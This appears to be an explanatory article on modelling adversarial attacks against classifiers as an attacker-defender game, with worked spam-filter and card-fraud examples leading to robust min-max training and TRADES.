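# Modelling attacks on neural networks as a game between attacker and defender

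## Background: classifiers, perturbed inputs and two-player games

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input that makes its output wrong. The changes that have received most attention are too small for a person looking at the altered picture to notice. The defender chooses the model and wants it to make few errors. The attacker alters the inputs and hopes to gain something from the errors, but altering an input usually takes effort or makes it less useful. The best choice for each depends on what the other does. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, and researchers have applied it to machine learning since 2004, first to spam filters and later to image recognition. The standard method for training a network to withstand attacks is derived from a game in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

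### Classifiers and losses

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "panda" or "gibbon". In a neural network, this function is a long chain of weighted sums with simple non-linear functions in between, and the weights are the model's parameters, θ. Training adjusts these parameters using examples whose correct label, y, is already known.

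The last layer of the network usually produces one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores for a picture of a panda are 2 for "panda", 1 for "gibbon" and 0 for "ostrich". The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, which here is the correct label, "panda".

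A loss function ℓ(θ, x, y) measures how bad the model's output is for one example. The most natural choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over the data is the classification error. The usual choice in training is cross-entropy, which for a single true label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. For the panda it is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If a slight change to the picture moves the scores to 1.6, 1.4 and 0, "panda" still has the highest probability, 0.495, so the 0-or-1 loss stays at 0, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.70.

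This sensitivity is the reason for using it. Training takes small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and an error count that stays flat and then jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) explain that their training objective is the misclassification error under attack if the loss counts errors, but that in practice a smooth surrogate loss replaces the count. Both players care about the misclassification error, and a surrogate such as cross-entropy stands in for it.

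### Perturbed inputs

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training data. This does not guarantee a low loss on inputs that are very close to the data but rarely occur naturally, and attackers search among these inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the model to give the wrong output. The change to the original input x is called the perturbation, δ, and the altered input is x + δ.

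The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value in a picture of a panda by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss at that pixel. This step matches the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the reproduction in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows.

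A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the max norm is the largest entry in absolute value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. For the two-pixel perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04), these norms are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.07. The allowed set Δ is usually a ball of radius ε, which contains all perturbations whose norm is at most ε, and ε is the attacker's budget. With ε = 0.045, δ lies inside the max-norm ball but outside the Euclidean one, so a budget means little unless the norm is specified. The norm also affects which perturbation does the most damage. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, point out that if one treats the loss as linear near x, the most damaging step in a max-norm ball changes every pixel by the same amount, while in an ℓ1 ball it changes only one pixel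 or a few.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small perturbations to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Shifting each of the n inputs to a weighted sum by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, increases the sum by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the increase is 7, whereas the panda's score in the example above led by only 1. The max norm of the perturbation is still 0.007, however many pixels the picture has.

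Random noise has no such alignment with the weights, and it does far less damage. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random noise with perturbations computed for a specific model, using handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was 51%. The computed perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, brought accuracy to zero. A defender who prepares for average noise is therefore not prepared for an attacker who chooses δ to suit the model, and a description of the situation has to include the attacker's choice.

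### Two players and a table of payoffs

A game consists of players, their strategies, a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies, and rules about who knows what and who moves when. In an attack on a classifier, the defender's strategy is a choice of parameters θ, and the attacker's is a choice of perturbation from Δ for each input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals and training data, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels.

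A game with two strategies per player is enough to define the remaining terms. The payoffs below come from Mehta's lecture slides, *Stackelberg Eq. & Nash Bargaining*. The defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff, and the second is the attacker's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

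A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other has chosen. Up is the defender's best response to either column, since 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. The attacker's best response to Up is Left. If both players choose at the same time, the outcome is Up and Left with payoffs (1, 1), and neither can gain by changing only their own choice. A pair of choices with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one.

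If the defender instead moves first and the attacker sees the move, the game becomes a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the defender commits to Down, the attacker's best response is Right, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Down is the worse row for the defender against every fixed column, but committing to it doubles the defender's payoff because it changes the attacker's reply. The commitment must be binding, because once the attacker has settled on Right, the defender would rather switch to Up and collect 3.

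The defender can do better still with a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender commits to Up with probability p and Down with probability 1 − p, and the attacker sees p but not the outcome of the draw. The attacker then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right remains a best response when p is at most 1/2. The defender's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which reaches 2.5 at p = 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the attacker is indifferent, and the usual convention settles the tie in the leader's favour. Slides from the University of Illinois set up the same calculation as one linear program per column, and the leader takes the best solution. The attacker's expected payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.5, but the follower does not lose out in every game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives necessary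 and sufficient conditions, for two-by-two games, under which the follower does worse than at any Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play.

The game in the table is general-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs need not be opposite. Both players prefer (Down, Right) to (Down, Left). Replacing each of the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum, so that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Left and Right then represent perturbations that fool only model Up and only model Down, respectively. A defender who moves first loses 1 whichever model it picks. If the attacker moves first, the defender picks the model that the chosen perturbation does not fool and loses nothing. The order of moves matters in this game too, but here moving first is a disadvantage.

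In zero-sum games going first never helps. Write G(θ, δ) for the amount that passes from defender to attacker. Then

max_δ min_θ G(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_δ G(θ, δ).

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker chooses first and the defender replies; on the right side, the order is reversed. For any θ′ and δ′, the minimum of G(θ, δ′) over θ is at most G(θ′, δ′), which is at most the maximum of G(θ′, δ) over δ. This holds in particular for the δ′ that maximises the first quantity and the θ′ that minimises the last, which proves the inequality.

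In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 0 and 1, and there is no Nash equilibrium without randomness because one player always wants to switch. If each player instead tosses a fair coin, the attacker's expected payoff is 1/2 and neither player can improve on it, so with mixed strategies both sides equal 1/2. John von Neumann proved in the 1920s that mixed strategies make the two sides equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. A neural network has a continuum of possible parameters and its owner normally deploys a single model, so equality for such a game needs a separate argument.

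Gilmer and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in practical terms. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Most research on defences has studied the harder case, in which the defender goes first.

### From spam filters to min-max training

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacks against classifiers to 2004, ten years earlier than many papers on deep networks do. The earliest work they know of dealt with spam. In it, *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game with costs on both sides and left open whether it has an equilibrium in general. Their spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, thought that unrealistic and asked how an attacker could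 learn enough about a filter to get past it. Biggio and Roli recount that real spammers began hiding their text inside attached images in 2005 and, once filters could extract that text, added noise patterns to defeat the extraction. A defender who repairs the filter after each new trick is always one step behind, so it was natural to ask whether training could anticipate the attacker's reply.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) assumed a worst-case attacker who may set up to K features of each input to zero. The defender minimises the loss from the most harmful deletion, and the paper reduced this problem to one that standard software solves efficiently. In a synthetic test with one very informative feature, the error of an ordinary classifier rose as that feature went missing more often, while the error of the new classifier stayed roughly constant. But a spammer wants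 sales and has no interest in harming the filter's owner for its own sake. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) therefore gave the two players separate objectives and looked for conditions under which exactly one equilibrium exists. Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) supplied a corrected theorem for players who move simultaneously. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) had already introduced a leader-follower version for attackers who can probe the filter first. These prediction games used models that are linear in a fixed set of features, which excluded deep networks.

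Szegedy and colleagues studied perturbed inputs to deep networks, but did not describe the problem as a game. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a label of their choice, and found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied. In one set of pictures, every perturbed image was labelled "ostrich". Many of the perturbed inputs also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data. The search was too slow for routine use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient step and trained on the results, which cut the error on digits perturbed in this way from 89.4% to 17.9%. They remarked that one could interpret the procedure as learning to play "an adversarial game". In 2015, Huang and colleagues and, separately, Shaham and colleagues built this interpretation into the training objective by choosing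 the parameters that minimise the largest loss any perturbation in the allowed ball can cause.

Both groups approximated that largest loss by treating the network as linear near each input, so an attacker who searched longer might still find an input with a much larger loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues investigated this possibility with a many-step search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Gilmer and colleagues questioned which attackers the ball is supposed to describe. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check, but can crop the picture or re-film it from a television screen, since viewers will accept visible changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. This attacker is limited by how much change viewers will tolerate, which a small ε does not express.

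## Writing down what each player gains and pays

The boxing-match streamer who disguises the video loses viewers, the spammer who disguises a message loses sales, and a fraudster who needs a different bank card has to buy one. To predict which inputs these attackers will send, the defender has to write down their losses and gains in the same units.

### Two payoffs and two penalties

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of play. The defender knows which perturbations are allowed and picks a training procedure. The attacker, knowing that procedure, then picks an attack procedure, and the defender trains and deploys the model. The defender wins if the model's error on attacked inputs and its error on unaltered inputs both stay below thresholds fixed in advance.

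A win-or-lose rule does not show how much is at stake for either player. In the more general form, an attacker who adds δ to an input x with label y receives

U(θ, δ) = g(θ, x + δ, y) − λc(δ).

Here g is the gain from the model's output on the altered input, c is the attacker's penalty, and the weight λ converts that penalty into units of gain. The attacker's best response δ* is the perturbation in Δ with the highest payoff. It is zero if no change is worth its cost. The defender chooses θ to minimise

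J(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] + P(θ) + R(θ), where P(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y) − ℓ(θ, x, y)].

E is the average over the data. The first term is the ordinary loss, and P is the defender's penalty. R contains any other terms that depend only on θ, such as a regularisation term that discourages large weights, or a term for false alarms if the loss does not already include them.

The two penalties are easy to confuse because they share a name. The attacker incurs c(δ) for making a perturbation, and the defender incurs P when the perturbation works. The slight change to the panda picture raised the cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.70, so that picture added 0.29 to P, regardless of c(δ).

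The gain g may depend on which wrong label the network outputs. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) represents this gain as a table with one entry for each pair of true and output labels. For example, a seller on an online marketplace wants a product to look more expensive than it is, never cheaper. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from having a "stop" sign classified as "yield" than from having one kind of turning restriction classified as another.

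They measured the effect of ignoring such preferences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained against an attacker who gains from any error had 45.5% accuracy against that attacker. Its accuracy averaged 58.5% when the attacker gained from only three wrong labels per class, and 69.9% when the attacker gained from only one. On unaltered pictures it reached 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained network, so if nobody attacks, the defender loses 13.3 percentage points of accuracy with no benefit.

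The description of the game should also include how often attacks occur, because on these figures that determines which network is more accurate. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, and a share s of all pictures comes from the attacker. The two networks are equally accurate when 93.1(1 − s) = 79.8(1 − s) + 45.5s, which gives s = 0.23. If attacks are rarer than that, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall.

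### A spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues filled in both payoffs for spam filtering. The attacker can alter only spam, and each message yields the following utilities.

| True label | Filter's label | Defender's utility | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam | 1 | 0 |
| Spam | Legitimate | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate | Spam | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |
| Legitimate | Legitimate | 1 | 0 |

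Each change to a message also reduces the attacker's payoff. The framework can reduce the defender's payoff for measuring features too, but the features of an email take almost no effort to measure, so the experiments did not test this.

The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter, which treats the words of a message as if they occurred independently. It labels a message as spam when the odds of spam exceed a threshold set by the defender's utilities. With a penalty of 10 for a false alarm, the threshold is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. With a penalty of 1,000, it is 500.5, so the filter blocks only messages that are almost certainly spam.

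The attacker moves next, knowing the filter exactly. In a naive Bayes filter, each word adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam, and the amount is negative for words typical of legitimate mail. Suppose a message has log odds of 4.0. The threshold is ln 5.5, or 1.7, so the attacker must lower the log odds by 2.3. If each added word lowers them by 0.5 and costs 1, the attacker needs five words and nets 20 − 5 = 15. If the best available words lower them by only 0.1 each, the attacker needs 23 words, which cost more than the 20 to be gained, and so leaves the message alone. When words differ in cost and effect, finding the sufficient set with the lowest total cost is as hard as the knapsack problem. Dalvi and colleagues solved it to any desired precision by rounding the log odds and building up the answer word by word.

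The defender then builds a new filter to counter this best response. For an incoming message x′, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into x′. It includes x′ itself only if the attacker would have sent it unaltered. This sum replaces the old probability of seeing x′ among spam, and, as before, the filter chooses the label with the higher expected utility.

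Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attacker could add a word or replace one with a synonym at a cost of 1, or add text at a cost of 0.1 per character. A gain of 20 therefore covers at most 20 words or 200 characters. The results below are for a false-alarm cost of 10.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes: missed spam | Naive Bayes: false alarms | New filter: missed spam | New filter: false alarms |
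|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Added words got every spam message past the old filter. Based on these counts, the attack lowered the defender's average utility per message from 0.93 to 0.66, and the new filter raised it to 0.94. The new filter also avoided the two false alarms. It is designed on the assumption that spam will be disguised, so it no longer flags a legitimate message that resembles undisguised spam.

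That improvement depends on the attacker behaving as predicted, and in this experiment the defender knew that the attacker had planned against the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues also ran more rounds with an attacker who could only add words, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. When spammers overused certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped those words, and a round later they were useful again.

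### What a disguise costs

Lowd and Meek measure every change from an ideal message, the one that makes the best sales pitch. In the notation used here, their attacker's penalty is

c(δ) = a₁|δ₁| + a₂|δ₂| + … + aₙ|δₙ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name should have a higher price than deleting most other words. If all prices are 1 and each feature records whether a word is present, c simply counts the words changed.

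Lowd and Meek's attacker has no explicit gain and looks for the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through. They call this message's cost the minimal adversarial cost. In the general form above, the attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds this cost.

An attacker can evade a linear filter with continuous features at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold, and two features have weights 2 and 3 and unit costs 1 and 4. Changing the first feature by 3 units costs 3, while changing the second by 2 units costs 8. An attacker who does not know the weights can estimate them by submitting test messages and seeing which ones pass. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of tests needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. For features that are either present or absent, with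 equal costs, they prove that the attacker can get within twice the minimal cost. Keeping a linear filter secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can test it freely.

A disguise can also make a successful attack less valuable. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) gives the example of malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers. A detector flags computers that send too many emails in a day. The attacker can stay under any limit by sending fewer emails, but loses income for each one not sent. Lowering the limit further would flag too many legitimate computers, so both players may reach a point where neither wants to change anything.

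Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues write the profit from an item that passes the classifier as max(k − a|change|, 0), where k is the item's undisguised value and a is the value lost per unit of change. The attacker moves first, and the defender retrains the classifier after seeing the altered data. In their simulation, legitimate items had feature values centred on 5 and malicious ones had values centred on 1, so the classifier initially misclassified only 0.2% of items. With k = 1, moving an item from 1 to 5 leaves a profit of 1 − 4a, which is 0.6 at a = 0.1, 0.2 at a = 0.2 and zero once a reaches 0.25. As they raised a from 0 to 0.7, the attacker's best transformation moved back towards no change, and the error rate fell close to its initial level. Defenders can sometimes raise a in practice. For example, a lender can make home ownership harder to fake by checking whether loan applicants really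 own their homes.

The attacker's expected payoff depends on whether disguising an attack lowers it every time or only when the attack succeeds. In Dalvi's model, adding words lowers the spammer's payoff even if the filter blocks the message, while the attacker in Kantarcıoğlu's model loses value only on items that get through. Suppose a successful attack gains 20, the disguise takes away 8, and the attack has a 30% chance of passing. If the attacker loses the 8 either way, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 20 − 8 = −2, so the attack is not worth making. If the attacker loses it only on success, the expected payoff is 0.3 × (20 − 8) = 3.6, so the attack is worth making.

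The attacker's penalty usually takes one of a few forms, each suited to a different kind of attacker. A hard limit on size allows any change within the budget ε without penalty and rules out larger ones. It suits an attacker who has a fixed sum to spend, or who must stay below the point at which an inspector notices. A penalty per unit of change suits an attacker whose product gets worse as they disguise it. A fixed penalty per attacked input, regardless of the size of the change, suits an attacker who needs a new account or an hour's work for each input, and it makes them choose which inputs are worth attacking.

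The cost of being detected depends on the model as well as on the perturbation, so it cannot be written as c(δ) alone. A stricter detector catches the same perturbation more often. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) suggests estimating the probability of detection and subtracting the expected loss from the attacker's gain.

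### A fraud detector with numbers filled in

Kireev and colleagues used a public dataset of about 600,000 card transactions, where the attacker gains the amount of the transaction. They set the price of disguising the device at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at about $20, the going rate on darknet markets based in the United States. The example below uses their prices, but its other numbers are invented.

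A fraudster attempts a disguised $50 transaction. The bank can run a lenient or a strict detector, and the fraudster knows the chance of passing each one. The fraudster's expected payoff against either detector is the chance of passing it times $50, minus the cost of the disguise.

| Fraudster changes | Cost | Passes lenient detector | Payoff | Passes strict detector | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
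| Nothing | $0 | 10% | $5.00 | 5% | $2.50 |
| Device and email | $0.30 | 40% | $19.70 | 20% | $9.70 |
| Device, email and card | $20.30 | 90% | $24.70 | 50% | $4.70 |

The fraudster's best response to the lenient detector is to change everything. Against the strict detector, the new card costs more than it brings in, so the fraudster changes only the device and the email.

Now suppose a card costs $30. Changing everything yields $14.70 against the lenient detector, less than the $19.70 from the cheap disguise, so the fraudster stops buying cards. A card is worth buying only if it costs less than $25, because it raises a $50 transaction's chance of passing by 50 percentage points.

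To compare the detectors, we assume the bank loses $50 on each fraud that passes and $5 on each genuine transaction it blocks. For every 1,000 transactions, there are ten fraud attempts, and the lenient detector blocks 20 genuine transactions while the strict one blocks 60.

| Detector | Price of card | Ordinary fraud loss | Defender's penalty P | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $20 | $50 | $400 | $100 | $550 |
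| Lenient | $30 | $50 | $150 | $100 | $300 |
| Strict | $20 or $30 | $25 | $75 | $300 | $400 |

The ordinary fraud loss is what the bank would lose if the fraudsters changed nothing. If a card costs $20, the strict detector is better by $150. If it costs $30, the lenient one is better by $100. The bank's choice therefore depends on the market price of a card, which it cannot observe directly.

The bank knows the transaction amounts and the number of blocked customers from its own records, and it can test how often each disguise passes. It has to guess the prices of the disguises and the damage done by annoying a genuine customer. The table also leaves out what happens to a fraudster who gets caught. Suppose each blocked attempt costs the fraudster an account worth $20. With cards at $30 and the lenient detector, the cheap disguise now yields 19.70 − 0.6 × 20 = $7.70 and the full disguise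 yields 14.70 − 0.1 × 20 = $12.70, so the fraudster goes back to buying cards. Punishing failed attempts makes fraud less profitable, but it also makes a good disguise more valuable, and in this case the bank's losses go up.

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's prices, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays that amount also withstands one who pays more. In the example, the defender would assume a price of $20 and run the strict detector, which wastes $100 per 1,000 transactions if the true price is $30.

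They tested two defences on the card transactions and on about 300,000 home-loan applications to see what happens when the defender gets the attacker's motives wrong. One was designed for an attacker who would spend the same amount on any example. The other allowed for more spending where the gain was larger, so it protected a $2,000 transaction more heavily than a $20 one. On the loans, the equal-budget defence did little against a profit-seeking attacker, and at one setting it increased the attacker's profit. The defence that took gains into account improved robustness against both profit-seeking attackers and attackers with a fixed budget, so it is the safer choice when the defender is unsure which kind to expect.

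### Which attackers a norm ball describes

Most research on image classifiers doesn't specify what each player gains or loses. The attacker gets a random picture from the data and may change it within the norm ball without penalty. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers work this way. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that a person couldn't notice, and found no convincing case. A malware writer can make any change that leaves the program working. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning.

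They add that an attacker may not need a perturbation. Every classifier makes some errors on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can keep submitting them until one is misclassified. Many of the defences they reviewed raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack more effective.

To test the objection, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet defeated within its intended max-norm budget of 0.3. When they ignored the budget and altered only the background pixels, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, though the digits remained easy to read. In another attack they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and half of the time they needed no more than about six tries to cause an error.

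The reply is that Goodfellow (a co-author of both papers), Shlens and Szegedy meant the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If ε is small enough, the altered picture must still show the same thing, so a computer can score the model without asking a person to label the picture. They hoped a solution would carry over to other attacks. Goodfellow also defends the study of small perturbations as basic research that may help security later.

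So far the solutions have not carried over well. Dai and colleagues report an evaluation of defences designed for several attack types or for unforeseen ones. Even the best was right only 3.3% of the time against the attack that reduced its accuracy most. A norm ball remains useful for checking whether a training method can withstand a precisely defined attacker. But a defender who has a particular fraudster or spammer in mind needs to show separately that the ball contains the changes that person would make.

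### When neither player knows the other's payoffs

All the calculations so far assume that the defender knows the attacker's gains and costs. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all the other's parameters, and conceded that this is unlikely in practice. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification*, reject the assumption for security problems, where attackers have good reason to hide what they want. They propose adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method in which the defender treats the attacker's gains and costs as unknown and assigns probabilities to their possible values.

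To estimate the probability of each attack, the defender first draws random values for the attacker's gain, costs, attitude to risk and estimate of the chance of being caught, then computes the attacker's best response. The defender repeats this many times and uses the share of draws that lead to a given attack as the probability of that attack. Each original spam message then counts towards the probability of x′ in proportion to the probability that the attacker would turn it into x′, whereas in Dalvi's filter it counts either fully or not at all.

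The same idea applies to the bank. If it believes with probability p that a card costs $20, and otherwise $30, the lenient detector has an expected cost of 300 + 250p dollars, and the strict one costs $400 either way. The strict detector is therefore better when p is above 0.4. Using the average of the two prices instead would not be equivalent. At p = 0.5 the average is $25, the price at which the fraudster is indifferent, so the result would depend on how the bank breaks the tie.

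Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with an attacker who could add one word. Under attack, a naive Bayes filter had 76.1% accuracy and missed half of the spam, while their Bayesian filter had 91.9% accuracy and missed 17.7%. In these tests the attacker's true gains and costs matched the averages that the defender had assumed, which favours their method.

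A further test compared the Bayesian filter with one that assumed a single fixed value for the attacker's estimate of the risk of being caught. The two filters performed about equally well when the attacker's actual estimate was close to that value, but the Bayesian filter was more accurate when the estimate was further away. Assuming too much uncertainty also reduced accuracy, so the defender still benefits from information about the attacker.

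The method has its own difficulties. The attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, which depends on what the defender is thought to believe about the attacker, so the analyst has to stop at some level and assign a vague distribution there. The computation also grows quickly, since the number of possible disguises doubles with every word in the vocabulary. Naveiro and colleagues kept it manageable by limiting the attacker to one or two added words, and left neural networks to future work.

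In Ehrenberg and colleagues' model, the defender lists the gain tables that the attacker might plausibly have and trains the model against the worst of them, without using probabilities. A short list preserves more accuracy on unaltered inputs but may omit the attacker's real aims. If the list contains every possible table, the worst case is an attacker who gains from any error.

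## Reducing the defender's penalty to a maximum over perturbations

The defender's penalty P depends on the attacker's best response, so computing it normally requires knowing the attacker's gains and costs. The bank in the fraud example had to guess some of them. A defender can avoid this by assuming that the attacker gains exactly the damage done to the model and has no cost for any perturbation in Δ. P is then the difference between two losses, one of which cancels against the defender's ordinary loss, leaving the robust objective.

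### The cancellation

Under this assumption, the attacker's penalty c(δ) is zero everywhere in Δ, and the gain is

g(θ, x + δ, y) = ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ, x, y).

The attacker sees θ but cannot change it, so the second term is constant for the attacker. The perturbation that maximises the difference is therefore the one that maximises ℓ(θ, x + δ, y). Suppose the attacker can leave the panda picture alone, for a loss of 0.41, or choose between two perturbations with losses of 0.55 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.41 from each loss gives damage of 0, 0.14 or 0.29, and the order of the three options stays the same.

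Putting this best response into the definition of the defender's penalty gives

P(θ) = E[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)] − E[ℓ(θ, x, y)],

where the maximum runs over Δ. P is never negative, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0. The defender's total, leaving out the term R(θ) that has nothing to do with the attack, is

E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] + P(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] + E[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)] − E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] = E[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

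This is the robust objective. For the panda picture, the sum is 0.41 + 0.29 = 0.70, the loss on the altered picture.

The ordinary loss is constant for the attacker but changes when the defender changes θ, so the defender must not drop it from P. The defender also cannot minimise P alone. A model that assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two labels, whatever the input, has P = 0 because no perturbation changes its output. But this model is useless, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every input.

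Mądry and colleagues start directly from the robust objective and trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They value it because a small worst-case loss rules out every attack in Δ, including those that nobody has invented yet. If the model misclassifies an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2. The share of inputs that an attacker can get the model to misclassify is therefore at most the robust objective divided by ln 2. If the robust objective is 0.2, for example, this share is at most 29%.

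### Giving the penalty a weight

A defender may want P to count for more or less than the ordinary loss. With a weight β on the penalty, the total becomes

E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] + βP(θ) = (1 − β)E[ℓ(θ, x, y)] + βE[max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

The defender's objective is exactly the robust objective only when β = 1, which removes the ordinary loss. When β = 0, the defender ignores the attack, and values in between give a weighted average of the two losses. The invented figures below show how which of three models is best can depend on β.

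| Model | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Total, β = 0.25 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Model A has the lowest total at β = 0.25, and model B has the lowest at β = 1. At β = 2, model C has the lowest total, even though it is worse than B both with and without an attack. When β is above 1, the ordinary loss has a negative weight, so a model can lower its total by doing worse on unaltered inputs.

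When β is between 0 and 1, it can represent the share of inputs that the attacker alters. If the attacker alters a randomly chosen share s of the inputs, the expected loss is (1 − s) times the ordinary loss plus s times the worst-case loss, which is the total above with β = s. A defender who expects attacks on a tenth of the inputs would set β to 0.1, and one who expects an attack on every input would set it to 1.

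Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight (β = 0.5) in all their experiments. This value was their initial guess, and they saw no need to search for a better one. Training this way also reduced one network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Shaham and colleagues used β = 1, so their network trained only on perturbed inputs.

### Penalising disagreement: TRADES

If the loss counts errors, P is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but would get wrong under some allowed perturbation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls this share the boundary error, since such inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. The error under attack is the ordinary error plus the boundary error.

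Their training method, TRADES, keeps cross-entropy for the ordinary error and replaces the boundary error with a smooth measure of how far a perturbation can move the model's prediction. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. The defender minimises

E[ℓ(θ, x, y) + β max_δ D(p(x), p(x + δ))].

D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over labels of p(x) ln(p(x)/p(x + δ)) and equals zero when the two predictions agree. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ, but λ already has another meaning here. For the panda picture, the perturbation changes the probabilities from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.495, 0.405, 0.100), which gives D = 0.064. The same perturbation adds 0.29 to the cross-entropy, so a given β has a different effect in TRADES than in the weighted total above, and setting β = 1 does not turn TRADES into the robust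 objective.

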